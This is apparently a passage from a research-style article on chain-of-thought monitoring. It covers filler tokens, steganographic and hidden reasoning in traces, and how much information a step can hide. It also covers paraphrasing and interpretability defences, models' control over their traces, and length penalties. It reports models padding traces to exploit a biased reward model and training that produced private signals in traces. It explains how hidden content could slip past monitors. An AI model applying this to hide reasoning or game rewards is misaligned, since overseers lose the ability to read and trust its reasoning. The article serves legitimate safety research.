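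OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If so, looping gives it sequential depth that dots cannot, and it can carry out longer chains of dependent steps before it writes anything.

Neither a high no-CoT score nor a gain from filler shows that a model hides its reasoning when it is free to write. OpenAI calls no-CoT ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring relies on are getting weaker, and Taylor and colleagues say some weakened faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning.

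### Dots are not sentences

The dots in these experiments are very different from a step like "4 is even" in an ordinary trace. Researchers usually supply the dots and don't let the model write down any working. In an ordinary trace, the model can write an intermediate result at any point, but it also has to use some of its computation to choose its words, which it doesn't have to do when the dots are supplied.

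A model can benefit from empty text that it writes itself, at least when asked to write it. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing, not to reason in words, and gave it examples that contained filler. It produced the filler in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, up from 28.7% without filler. Baherwani and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 gained slightly more on multiplication when it wrote the word "pause" repeatedly (10.2 points) than when they supplied the same word (8.9 points).

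Ordinary words can also serve as filler, as the lists of colours and states show. Those lists were the same for every question, but a remark like "4 is even" depends on the problem, and the model could have written something else. Its choice of words may therefore carry information. Hiding information in text that looks ordinary is called steganography.

The test closest to natural reasoning had a largely negative result. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B two school-level word problems at a time and had it write a trace for each. They trained it with several rewards, one of which included a length penalty, to see whether it would do some of the work for the second problem while writing about the first. It never did, and instead found an easier way to earn each reward. When they deleted the first trace or replaced it with random text, they found no sign that the second answer depended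 on the first trace's content. But in a separate experiment on single problems, training did lead the model to use ordinary words in its trace as private signals.

In their work on steps that merely look like deliberation, Li and colleagues cut reasoning traces short, and the results suggest the same conclusion.

A few idle remarks in a long trace probably also do little to help the model. On the simplest addition task, DeepSeek V3 was most accurate with 100 to 500 filler tokens, and adding more did not help. A trace of several thousand tokens already gives a model far more tokens to compute with, many of them in useful steps. Idle remarks might matter more in a short trace, or just before the model commits to an answer.

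Baherwani and colleagues did not try natural reasoning text as filler, but they call it an obvious next experiment. One version would take traces for problems at the edge of a model's ability and compare accuracy when each unproductive step is left in, replaced with one dot per token, or deleted. If accuracy fell when the step was deleted but not when dots replaced it, the model was probably using the tokens and not the words. The benefit should also disappear once the filler can no longer draw on the question, a test that Qwen3-235B failed on multiplication.

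## Can harmless-looking steps carry encoded content?

Harmless-looking steps can in principle carry encoded content. Models have learned to hide short messages in ordinary text, but hiding a line of reasoning there has proved much harder.

Any information that goes with filler is in the model's internal states, whereas encoded content is in the choice of words. Another copy of the model could therefore recover encoded content from the text alone, and rewording a step can destroy it. Rewording filler matters less, since on one task DeepSeek V3 gained about as much from counting as from dots.

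Encoding could also let a model carry out longer chains of calculations in which each depends on the one before. The number of layers limits the length of such a chain, and dots don't raise that limit. A word that stands for a result could raise it by carrying the result back to the bottom layer. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, point out that the limit would then grow with the number of tokens. In principle, a 60-layer model could use 100 tokens for a chain of 6,000 calculations that no human reader could follow.

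### Messages and reasoning

Discussions of steganography often run together three different abilities:

| Ability | What the model does | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden message | Puts information it already has into ordinary text | Ordinary text |
| Unreadable reasoning | Works through a problem in a form people can't follow | Text that is obviously strange |
| Hidden reasoning | Works through one problem in text that seems to be about something else | Ordinary text |

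Encoded reasoning covers both kinds of reasoning in the table. If a model already has the answer, that 12 pens cost £8, and hides the 8 in an unrelated remark, the remark contains a hidden message. It would be hidden reasoning if the model hid the result of the division, 4, in its text, then read it back, doubled it and hid the 8.

The difference between hidden reasoning and a hidden message matters when an overseer draws conclusions from what a trace leaves out. If a plan takes a lot of written reasoning and the trace contains none, the overseer can infer that the model did not make the plan. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) explains that hidden reasoning would undermine this inference. The inference would still hold if the model hid only a message, because the model would have had to work out the message's content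 somewhere.

Reasoning can be unreadable even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when AISI tested the model, it found the reasoning traces more compressed than those of earlier OpenAI models, with more unclear phrases. The results also indicate that people could generally still follow the reasoning, and that some of the odd phrases would probably make sense in context.

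### How much room does an idle step leave?

Suppose a model has k equally acceptable ways to write a step. Its choice can tell a reader who knows the code which of k messages it means. The amount of information is

log₂(k) bits

where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Sixteen wordings give 4 bits, enough for a whole number from 0 to 15. Two such steps allow 16 × 16 = 256 combinations, or 8 bits, so the bits from separate steps add up.

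Useful steps can also carry some encoded content, because the model can choose their wording. It could write step 2 of the pens trace as "12 / 3 = 4" or "there are four threes in 12", but either way it has to get 4. The problem doesn't require the remark "4 is even", so the model could remark on something else or move on. If the division had 4 acceptable wordings, it could carry 2 bits. If the remark could be about any of 8 subjects, with 4 wordings for each, it could carry log₂(32), or 5 bits. A grader that accepts every harmless step would accept all 32 versions.

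Those figures assume that the model would otherwise use every version equally often. Suppose it has two wordings and normally uses one of them 90% of the time. To keep to that habit, it could hide an average of only

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

per step, instead of 1.

Ordinary text has plenty of room for encoded content in theory. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that answers to maths questions from Llama2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model, contained 521 bits of unpredictability on average, in about 800 characters. Much of that unpredictability presumably reflects real differences in content. To hide information in any of it, a model would have to learn a code and keep its visible text sensible.

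### What models have learned to do

Roger and Greenblatt showed that a model can learn to use encoded steps to give answers it could not reliably give without intermediate reasoning. The private signals Baherwani and colleagues observed are another code learned in training.

Schulz and colleagues found that models readily learned hidden messages and unreadable reasoning, but learned hidden reasoning much more slowly or not at all, except when the visible task left them many arbitrary choices. They suspect that hidden reasoning requires too much computation in a single pass through the model, which has to recover the last result, calculate the next one, encode it and continue the visible text. A visible task that allows almost anything may remove one of these demands.

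The exception matters for unproductive steps because a remark like "4 is even" is also an arbitrary choice. It may be easier to hide reasoning in a trace with many such remarks than in one where every step has to advance the solution. This is an extrapolation, since Schulz and colleagues did not test such remarks in natural traces. They recommend that monitors pay particular attention to arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code.

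These experiments probably overstate what ordinary training would produce, because the researchers explicitly asked or trained the models to hide things. But they gave the frontier models only instructions and examples, without training them to hide anything. The models that succeeded also tended to be the more capable ones, so hiding content may get easier as models improve.

### Rewording the trace

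One defence is to have a second model paraphrase each part of a trace before the first model continues from it. The idea goes back to Roger and Greenblatt, who measured how much hidden information survived the paraphrasing. The paraphraser has to be too weak to understand the code used to hide the information, or it might preserve the hidden message. In most of their tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased text from GPT-4.

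They did not expect the models of 2023 to be good at hiding information, so they wrote programs to do it. Each program hid a random message in an answer, and after paraphrasing, a decoder tried to recover it. If the message has n bits and the decoder gets it exactly right in a fraction f of cases, the estimated capacity is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For a 4-bit message, the estimated capacity C is 4 bits if the decoder always succeeds and 0 if it succeeds one time in 16, the rate for guessing. At a 50% success rate, C is about 1 bit rather than 2, because nobody can tell which decoded messages are right. The formula slightly underestimates capacity because it treats a nearly correct message as a complete failure, but two other estimates gave similar results.

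Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a model could pass on one of about eight values in every 1,000 characters. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this would make encoded reasoning mostly useless, although even 1 bit is enough to record the answer to a yes-or-no question.

Their conclusion assumes a paraphraser that also sees the question and keeps only what is relevant to it. This could make a large difference for unproductive steps. A plain paraphraser would turn "4 is even" into something like "four is an even number", which changes the wording but keeps the subject. In the example above, that removes 2 of the 5 bits. A paraphraser that keeps only relevant content should drop the whole remark, which would remove all 5 bits.

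How much paraphrasing reduced quality depended on the task. GPT-4 judged answers against a reference before and after paraphrasing. On maths questions, paraphrasing preserved almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. It also did better than having GPT-3.5-Turbo write new reasoning with GPT-4's answer as a hint, so paraphrasing evidently kept some of GPT-4's insights. On a more varied set of instructions, performance fell by 8%.

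The maths scores reflect how good the reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was right. The tests also used finished answers, so they don't show how well a model would continue from a paraphrased trace. That matters if the model can use its own phrasing more easily than someone else's.

Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5-Turbo added only 5% to the price of GPT-4's output in October 2023. The delay was a bigger problem, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4 and so made each answer take about 50% longer.

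A weak paraphraser may be unable to replace an unusual example with another, or to tell whether a detail in code matters. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is hard to paraphrase, such as an obscure example where a standard one would do. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that ordinary paraphrasing can miss information carried by the pattern of reasoning steps, but that a paraphraser aware of the encoding strategy can remove much of it.

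Rewording the steps can also test whether a model is using a code at all, because destroying the code should lower the model's accuracy. Tamera Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that the exact phrasing of a trace made little difference to accuracy on maths and logic problems. Roger and Greenblatt took this as evidence that models were not using encoded reasoning on those problems. The result is weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026.

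### Decoding from internal states

Paraphrasing can remove encoded content, but it doesn't reveal what the content was. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a simple code and its answers in plain English. They then tried to recover the reasoning from the model's internal states, without using any information about the code.

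The logit lens, which was later used to recover hidden values from filler, often showed the English word that the model was about to write in encoded form. This happened in the intermediate-to-late layers. A decoder collected the most likely word at each position in layer 58 and dropped repeats, and a small language model turned the remaining words into a readable paragraph. A larger model then graded the paragraph against the true reasoning.

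Each of the 50 test questions required two intermediate facts, such as the name of the first American woman in space and the state where she was born. The decoder recovered much of the reasoning. Keeping only high-confidence words improved the result significantly, but averaging over several layers hardly helped.

Fang and Marks acknowledge that the experiment favoured the decoder. The fine-tuning data were the original model's English traces converted into code, so the fine-tuned model may have kept much of its English-based internal processing. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English words so neatly.

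The coded traces were also obviously unreadable, so an overseer would know there was something to decode. If "4 is even" carried a hidden number, an overseer would have no such warning, and the logit lens might show little beyond the words of the remark. Fang and Marks did not test harmless-looking text like this.

### Can models control their traces?

According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. They suggest that training may put little direct pressure on traces, models may have little control over what they write there, or hidden reasoning may be hard to learn. Models gained much more control over their traces during 2026.

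In March 2026, OpenAI introduced CoT-Control, a test of whether models can follow instructions about their own traces. It contains more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark problem with an instruction such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of traces that comply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 models. The models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

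Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and further training reduced it. One open-weight model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did far better. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, managed only 16.1% and 1.7%. OpenAI compared traces of similar length because short ones are easier to control. In AISI's own test, Astra scored 93% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and control was again much weaker over long reasoning. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) also found that compliance declined with length, even in a model the researchers had trained for control.

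Unlike in earlier models, control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that the training put no significant direct pressure on the traces. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. Its later study of monitorability found that both reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase control.

A model with more control over what it writes isn't necessarily better at hiding content. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared twelve models on instructions to add or restyle text and instructions to leave something out. Models that were good at one adding or restyling task tended to be good at the others (average correlation 0.61) but worse at the leaving-out tasks (average correlation −0.29), so a single overall score can be misleading.

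Skill at leaving things out was often associated with lower monitorability, while skill at adding or restyling was mostly associated with higher monitorability. Neither skill is the same as encoding a result in word choice and decoding it later. A model might also learn a code in training without being able to produce one on request, so a low CoT-Control score can't rule out encoded content.

OpenAI therefore tested for hidden reasoning more directly, and found that when maths problems required written reasoning, neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol could solve them without a monitor detecting it. The monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant maths, which is easier than looking for an unknown plan. Failing to get hidden reasoning out of a model also doesn't prove the model is incapable of it.

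OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) infers that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also notes that its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade. But as models get better at solving tasks without a chain of thought, more tasks fall within that limit, and a model has less need to encode anything.

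## How can an overseer tell which steps matter?

An overseer can read a step and judge it, delete it, replace it with filler, or have the model continue many times from just before it. The overseer can also make the model answer early or look for the answer in its internal states. These tests often disagree because some measure whether a step is logically necessary or informative, while others measure its causal or computational effect.

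| Test | Sense it measures | Cost | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grader reads the step | Logical, or new to a reader | One pass by the grader | The model may not use a step that looks useful |
| Delete the step | Causal, mixed with computational | A few short answers per step | Other steps may repeat the content, and token positions disappear too |
| Replace it with filler of equal length | Causal, for the wording only; computational when compared with deletion | Same as deletion | Filler is odd text and can change how the model behaves |
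| Resample from that point | Causal, including effects through later steps | Thousands of long continuations per trace | The model may write the same thing later |
| Force an early answer | Causal, up to that point | Short answers after every step | Plans look idle |
| Probe internal states | None directly, but can suggest that later steps have no causal effect | Access to the model, plus labelled traces | Information can be present without being used |

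### Reading the step

Reading the steps is the only test that needs only the text, and process supervision relies on it. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, measured how well 25 models do it. They had GPT-4o add various kinds of flaws to correct solutions from PRM800K. In the redundancy category, the flaws are steps that could be removed without making the solution wrong. This category has 758 solutions of about 15 steps each, with an average of two redundant steps.

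The benchmark's score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding flawed steps and one for recognising good ones. An F1 score is high only if a grader finds most of the steps it is looking for and raises few false alarms. A grader that accepted every step would score about 46.5 on redundancy, because its F1 score would be very high for good steps and zero for redundant ones.

| Grader | All flaws | Redundant steps |
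|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.8 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 57.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 50.4 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 47.0 | 44.0 |

The 14 PRMs averaged 50.5 on redundancy, not far above the score for accepting everything. This is partly because their developers trained them to accept correct steps, and a redundant step is still correct. ReasonEval-7B, which scores redundancy separately, did best among the PRMs, although the larger 34B version reached only 54.8. Retraining on pairs of good and flawed solutions didn't help much either, raising Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's redundancy score from 49.1 to 52.5 in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*.

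The general-purpose models in that table are old, but newer ones also do poorly on redundancy. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test built from medical questions, with 14 kinds of error. Nine frontier models averaged 70.4 overall but 64.5 on solutions containing a redundant step, the lowest of the 14 averages. GPT-5.4 scored 68.0 on those solutions and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69.0. Some of the solutions also contained other errors, so these scores don't measure the detection of redundancy alone. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 87.5 after training on examples from the same benchmark.

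That suggests graders can learn to spot redundant steps, at least the kind that a language model inserts on request. Naturally occurring ones may be harder to spot. PRMBench also treats the original steps as good, even when they contribute nothing. For example, one published item from another category counts "Ok, now we just need to compute the sines" as a good step. A grader would lose points for flagging such remarks.

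Some benchmarks avoid the problem by not scoring these steps. VisualProcessBench has 26,950 human labels for steps in problems with images, and annotators could label a step neutral. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) explains that the overall score leaves out neutral steps, so how a grader treats them doesn't affect its score.

Even a grader that understands every step may not be able to tell which ones a model needs. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) sorted steps into important and removable ones by testing deletions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was then shown equal numbers of each and asked to tell them apart. It was right at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini may have understood the mathematics and still failed, because a step can be essential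 to the argument yet removable if the reasoning model can fill the gap itself.

### Deleting or replacing it

Deleting a single step often has no measurable effect, so Nikankin and colleagues deleted steps cumulatively. They tested five open-weight models on competition mathematics, using only problems that a model usually got wrong without written reasoning. They kept each deletion if the model still answered correctly from the remaining steps in at least four of five attempts. The remaining text also had to be something the model was reasonably likely to write, which ruled out a bare statement of the answer.

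Deleting steps using a measure of each step's influence inside the model left 18% to 31% of the steps leading up to the answer, compared with 31% to 43% when Gemini chose which steps to try first. Deleting in random order did better than following Gemini in all ten comparisons, but it took longer because every step was a candidate.

The pens trace shows why single deletions mislead. If someone deletes "12 / 3 = 4", the model can still copy £8 from step 4. If someone deletes step 4 instead, the 8 still appears in the check, in "8 / 2 = 4 groups". Each step looks idle because the other is still there. A cumulative test would detect the loss of both steps, but the order of deletion could determine which one appeared important.

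Deleting a step also removes its token positions, which takes away some room to compute. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) separates the effect of losing the content from the effect of losing the positions, in a chess model that reasons in four internal vectors instead of words. One test replaces all four vectors with an average taken from other boards, which removes the content but keeps the positions. Another test removes the positions too. In written reasoning, comparing deletion with equal-length filler separates the same two effects.

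But a row of dots in the middle of an argument is unlike anything the model would write, and that may itself affect the answer. Bogdan and colleagues tried a less disruptive method, which leaves the sentence in place but stops later tokens from drawing on it. The results agreed only modestly with those from resampling (an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together), and the researchers acknowledge that this method also gives the model an unnatural input.

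Deletion and replacement share another weakness if the researcher keeps the rest of the trace fixed. The model used the result of step 2 when it wrote step 4, so that result remains in the later text even after the researcher deletes step 2.

### Resampling and early answers

Resampling solves that problem by letting the model write everything after the step again. To compare the answers with and without a sentence, Bogdan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

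importance = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. Suppose that "12 / 3 = 4" raised the share of £8 answers from 80% to 95%. Treating all wrong answers as one, its importance would be 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.95) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.05), or about 0.14.

The traces in their study averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence produces 14,400 continuations per trace. If the average continuation is half as long as the trace, testing one trace takes about 30 million tokens, which is feasible for research on a mid-sized model but not for routine oversight. Small effects are also hard to distinguish from sampling noise, because an 80% success rate measured from 100 continuations has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

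Forcing an early answer takes much less computation, because the model writes only a few tokens after each step. But it can miss the most important sentence in a trace. In one of Bogdan and colleagues' examples, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. At sentence 13, it began converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually led to the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. The early-answer test missed the sentence, as it tends to miss plans in general.

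Testing early answers has the opposite weakness on easy problems. If a model can answer £8 right after reading the question, none of the six steps changes its early answer, so the whole trace looks idle. This is fair in the causal sense, but it doesn't mean the division is padding.

The test that Zhao and colleagues used to find decorative steps also relies on early answers. Its score for a step is

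score = ½ × (|E₁| + |E₀|)

E₁, the step's effect on the model's confidence when the earlier steps are intact, measures whether the model needs the step. E₀, the same effect when the earlier numbers are wrong, measures whether the step can lead the model to its original answer without support from the earlier steps.

E₀ makes this test fairer to checks than the other tests. Suppose that changing the numbers in the pens check lowers the model's confidence in £8 from 0.99 to 0.98 when the earlier steps are right, and from 0.40 to 0.05 when they are wrong. The score is then ½ × (0.01 + 0.35) = 0.18, far above the 0.005 cut-off for a decorative step. If the model ignored the check when the earlier steps were wrong, E₀ would be 0 and the score would be exactly 0.005, so the same check would count as decorative.

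Most steps score low. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues found that one large model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, which suggests that those steps mattered little even together. Its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps.

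The method works by changing the numbers in a step, so it can't test steps without numbers, such as "Let me be careful". Zhao and colleagues also describe the score as approximate, since it can miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

Decorative text can still contain useful information. Zhao and colleagues looked at cases in which a model failed to use a correct self-check and gave a wrong answer. When they adjusted the model's internal states at the check, it recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of those cases.

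### Looking inside the model

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question from the part of the trace written so far. They compared the probes with the answers the model gave when forced to answer early, and with a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same part of the trace and named an answer only if the model seemed to have settled on one.

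They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes and early answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor couldn't identify the answer until later. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

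On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved together, which suggests that the written reasoning contributed to the answers. Boppana and colleagues summarise the contrast as the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor gained accuracy over the trace. A value near zero means that they improved at about the same rate.

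| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Part of the gap on easy questions comes from the set-up, because the monitor could decline to answer while the probe always had to choose. The answer a probe reads can also change later in the reasoning. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. So the text after that point was mostly unnecessary, but it did improve some answers.

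They also looked at moments when a model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. If these were just for show, they should be equally common in traces where the model was sure all along. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, they were less than half as common when the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more (0.020 per step, against 0.045 in other traces). That counts against dismissing "wait, let me reconsider" as padding. But depending on the model and the questions, such remarks tended to follow a change in the internal answer, come before it, or show no clear relation to it.

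Probes can also tell important steps from removable ones. Those trained by Nikankin and colleagues were right 80% to 84% of the time, with access only to the step and the text before it. Probes trained on one model's internal states could predict which steps mattered in another model's reasoning. But the labels came from the deletion test, so a probe trained on them will learn that test's mistakes.

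Neither kind of probe shows that the model uses the information the probe finds. Showing this requires an intervention, such as the transplants between questions in the filler-token research. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) intervenes on the model's parameters rather than the text, and measures how the model's confidence in the answer changes.

### The tests on twelve pens

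The table shows the results each test would probably produce on the pens trace, for a model that can often but not always answer without writing out its reasoning. The last column covers the case where step 4 contains the slip 4 × 2 = 6.

| Test | "12 / 3 = 4" | "4 is even" | The check, no mistake | The check, after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's reading | Works | Idle | Idle, or some reassurance | Works |
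| Deletion | Idle, because step 4 gives the answer | Idle | Idle | Works if the model acts on it |
| Equal-length filler | Idle, for the same reason | Idle | Idle | Works if the model acts on it |
| Resampling | Works if the model sometimes gets the division wrong | Idle | Idle | Works, unless the model would have checked later anyway |
| Early answer | Works | Idle | Idle | Works if the model acts on it |
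| Probe | Idle if the answer is already readable | Idle | Idle | Works if the readable answer changes |

The tests give the same result for "4 is even", unless the model needs that step's tokens to compute. They give different results for the division, which the argument needs but this model may not. An overseer should rely on reading to judge whether the argument is sound, and on one of the causal tests to judge whether the trace shows how the model got its answer.

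For a step that checks the answer, the result depends less on which test is used than on whether the trace contains a mistake. Resampling can make a reliable habit of checking look worthless. If a researcher has the model replace the check with something else, and the model then checks its answer one sentence later, the final answers will be the same with and without the original check.

Much of the causal evidence also leaves out checks of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues cut each trace once it was sufficient to give the answer, partly to discard the verification that followed. Bogdan and colleagues ignored sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. They did find that self-checks earlier in a trace were among the sentences the model attended to most when generating later text. This is only suggestive, because attention doesn't show causation and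 also depends on a sentence's position.

A better way to test checking would be to plant a mistake in the reasoning for many problems, then compare accuracy when the check is kept, replaced with filler of equal length, or removed. At the slip and repair rates in the earlier example of a checking habit, checking would correct about two answers in 200 ordinary traces, but about 100 if all 200 had a planted mistake, which is far easier to measure.

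The planted mistakes would have to resemble the model's own. Working backwards from the answer to the number of pens catches faulty arithmetic but not a misread question. If the model had misread the price as £2 per pen and answered £24, dividing 24 by 2 would give 12 pens, and the wrong answer would pass the check.

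## What is lost when unproductive text is penalised or cut?

Developers can often cut reasoning traces by nearly half with little loss of accuracy, at least on easy problems. Deeper cuts do more harm, because some of the text that looks unproductive is the model checking its work, and some of it helps an overseer see why the model chose its answer.

### The case for penalties

Long traces take time and money to generate, and a person or another model then has to read them. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured the waste in early reasoning models in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. Asked for 2 plus 3, these models used 1,953% more tokens on average than ordinary language models. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, reached 5 after 39 tokens and then solved the problem twelve more times. Its full trace was 901 tokens long, and about 96% of it came after the first answer.

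Chen and colleagues counted each part of a trace that reaches an answer as a solution. On three sets of mathematics problems, when QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 found the right answer, the first solution already had it in more than 92% of cases. Both models also wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH and 3.0 on the two hardest. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) looked for the same kind of waste in answers to simple questions in other subjects.

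Penalties also discourage padding. *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, a post on LessWrong, describes a developer that trained its model's traces against a reward model with a length bias. The developer repeatedly found the model writing longer traces to exploit the bias, and tried to recalibrate the reward model each time. A shorter trace also has less unproductive text that could carry encoded content.

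### Three ways to press on length

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three penalties. The first, ThinkPrune, cuts off every attempt at a fixed number of tokens and gives a reward only if the remaining text has the right answer. The second, L1, puts a target length in the prompt and deducts points for missing it in either direction:

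reward = correct − α × |target − length|

where correct is 1 or 0 and α sets the strength of the penalty. The third, a group length penalty, compares several attempts at the same problem. A right answer earns 1 plus

β × (0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest))

where β is another weight. A wrong answer gets this term only when it is negative, so it never earns anything for being short.

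Suppose the pens trace takes 30 tokens with two steps and 90 with six. ThinkPrune scores the two versions the same as long as its limit is above 90. With a target of 90, L1 scores the six-step version higher, so it would reward padding. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) raises the same objection to exact targets, since a model can meet them by repeating itself. The group penalty scores the two-step version higher by the full weight β if the two versions are the shortest and longest attempts.

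The group penalty would also score a 30-token attempt the full β above a 31-token one if those were the shortest and longest in the group, because the formula divides by the gap between them. It therefore keeps favouring shorter traces however short they become, whereas ThinkPrune stops penalising length once traces fit the limit.

### Accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when training removes the later solutions. They took QwQ's own correct traces, pruned them in different ways, and trained the model to prefer the pruned versions to its longest traces. These are the results on 500 MATH problems:

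| What the pruned traces kept | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no pruning | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Everything up to the first correct solution | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| The same, plus the next correct solution | 92.8% | 1,331 |
| Only solutions that took a new approach | 91.8% | 1,286 |

Stopping at the first correct solution led to ten fewer correct answers on 500 problems, and keeping one more solution recovered nine of them, using about 17,500 extra tokens for each. The second solution often repeats the first one's method as a check, so a grader looking for redundancy would probably penalise it. But the differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

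The version with one extra solution also cut tokens by 46% to 49% on two easier sets, where accuracy changed by −0.1 and +1.2 percentage points. On the much harder 2024 AIME, tokens fell by 46% and accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. That drop is a difference of one problem out of 30, which is too small to show whether accuracy falls more on hard problems.

Stronger evidence that they do comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions with a seemingly mild length penalty, which applied only when all eight attempts at a question were correct, and only to attempts longer than the median. After 200 updates, the median trace on the science questions in CoT-Control had shrunk from 681 tokens to 230.

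| Test | Accuracy | Monitorability, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% → 44.3% | 3.79 → 3.48 |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test | 78.6% → 75.5% | 3.96 → 3.87 |
| AIME | 77.9% → 58.8% | 3.87 → 3.63 |

Anwar and colleagues call the effect on performance slight, which is fair for MMLU-Pro but not for AIME, where the model lost 19 points. The penalty applied only to questions that the model had just answered correctly eight times, and none of them came from AIME. The model seems to have learned to write less in general, which hurt it on problems that needed more working.

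Another of their measurements suggests that the penalty cut useful and idle text in similar proportions. They looked for passages that changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such passages made up 29.0% of those tested in the original model and 26.4% in the compressed one, while the average trace fell from 71 sentences to 24. The small drop in the percentage is within the margin of error, and it should have risen if compression had removed mainly idle text.

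In one published example, the question is how a hydrogen atom decays in two stages. The compressed model's trace states the rule that allows three intermediate states but continues with only one.

A length penalty can also change how a model approaches a task. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, another LessWrong post, Luc Feron and a co-author gave the small model Qwen3-4B a reward of

R = accuracy × (1 − α × σ(z))

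where accuracy is 1 or 0, z is how far the answer's length lies above or below the average for correct attempts, in standard deviations, and σ squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1. With α at 0.4, a right answer of average length earns 0.8 and a very long one earns little more than 0.6.

The model then had to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one. Before training, it went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. Afterwards it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had judged whole paragraphs at once. Each figure comes from about 100 attempts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Prompting the model to work step by step restored the word-by-word method, so the training had changed its default method without removing the skill.

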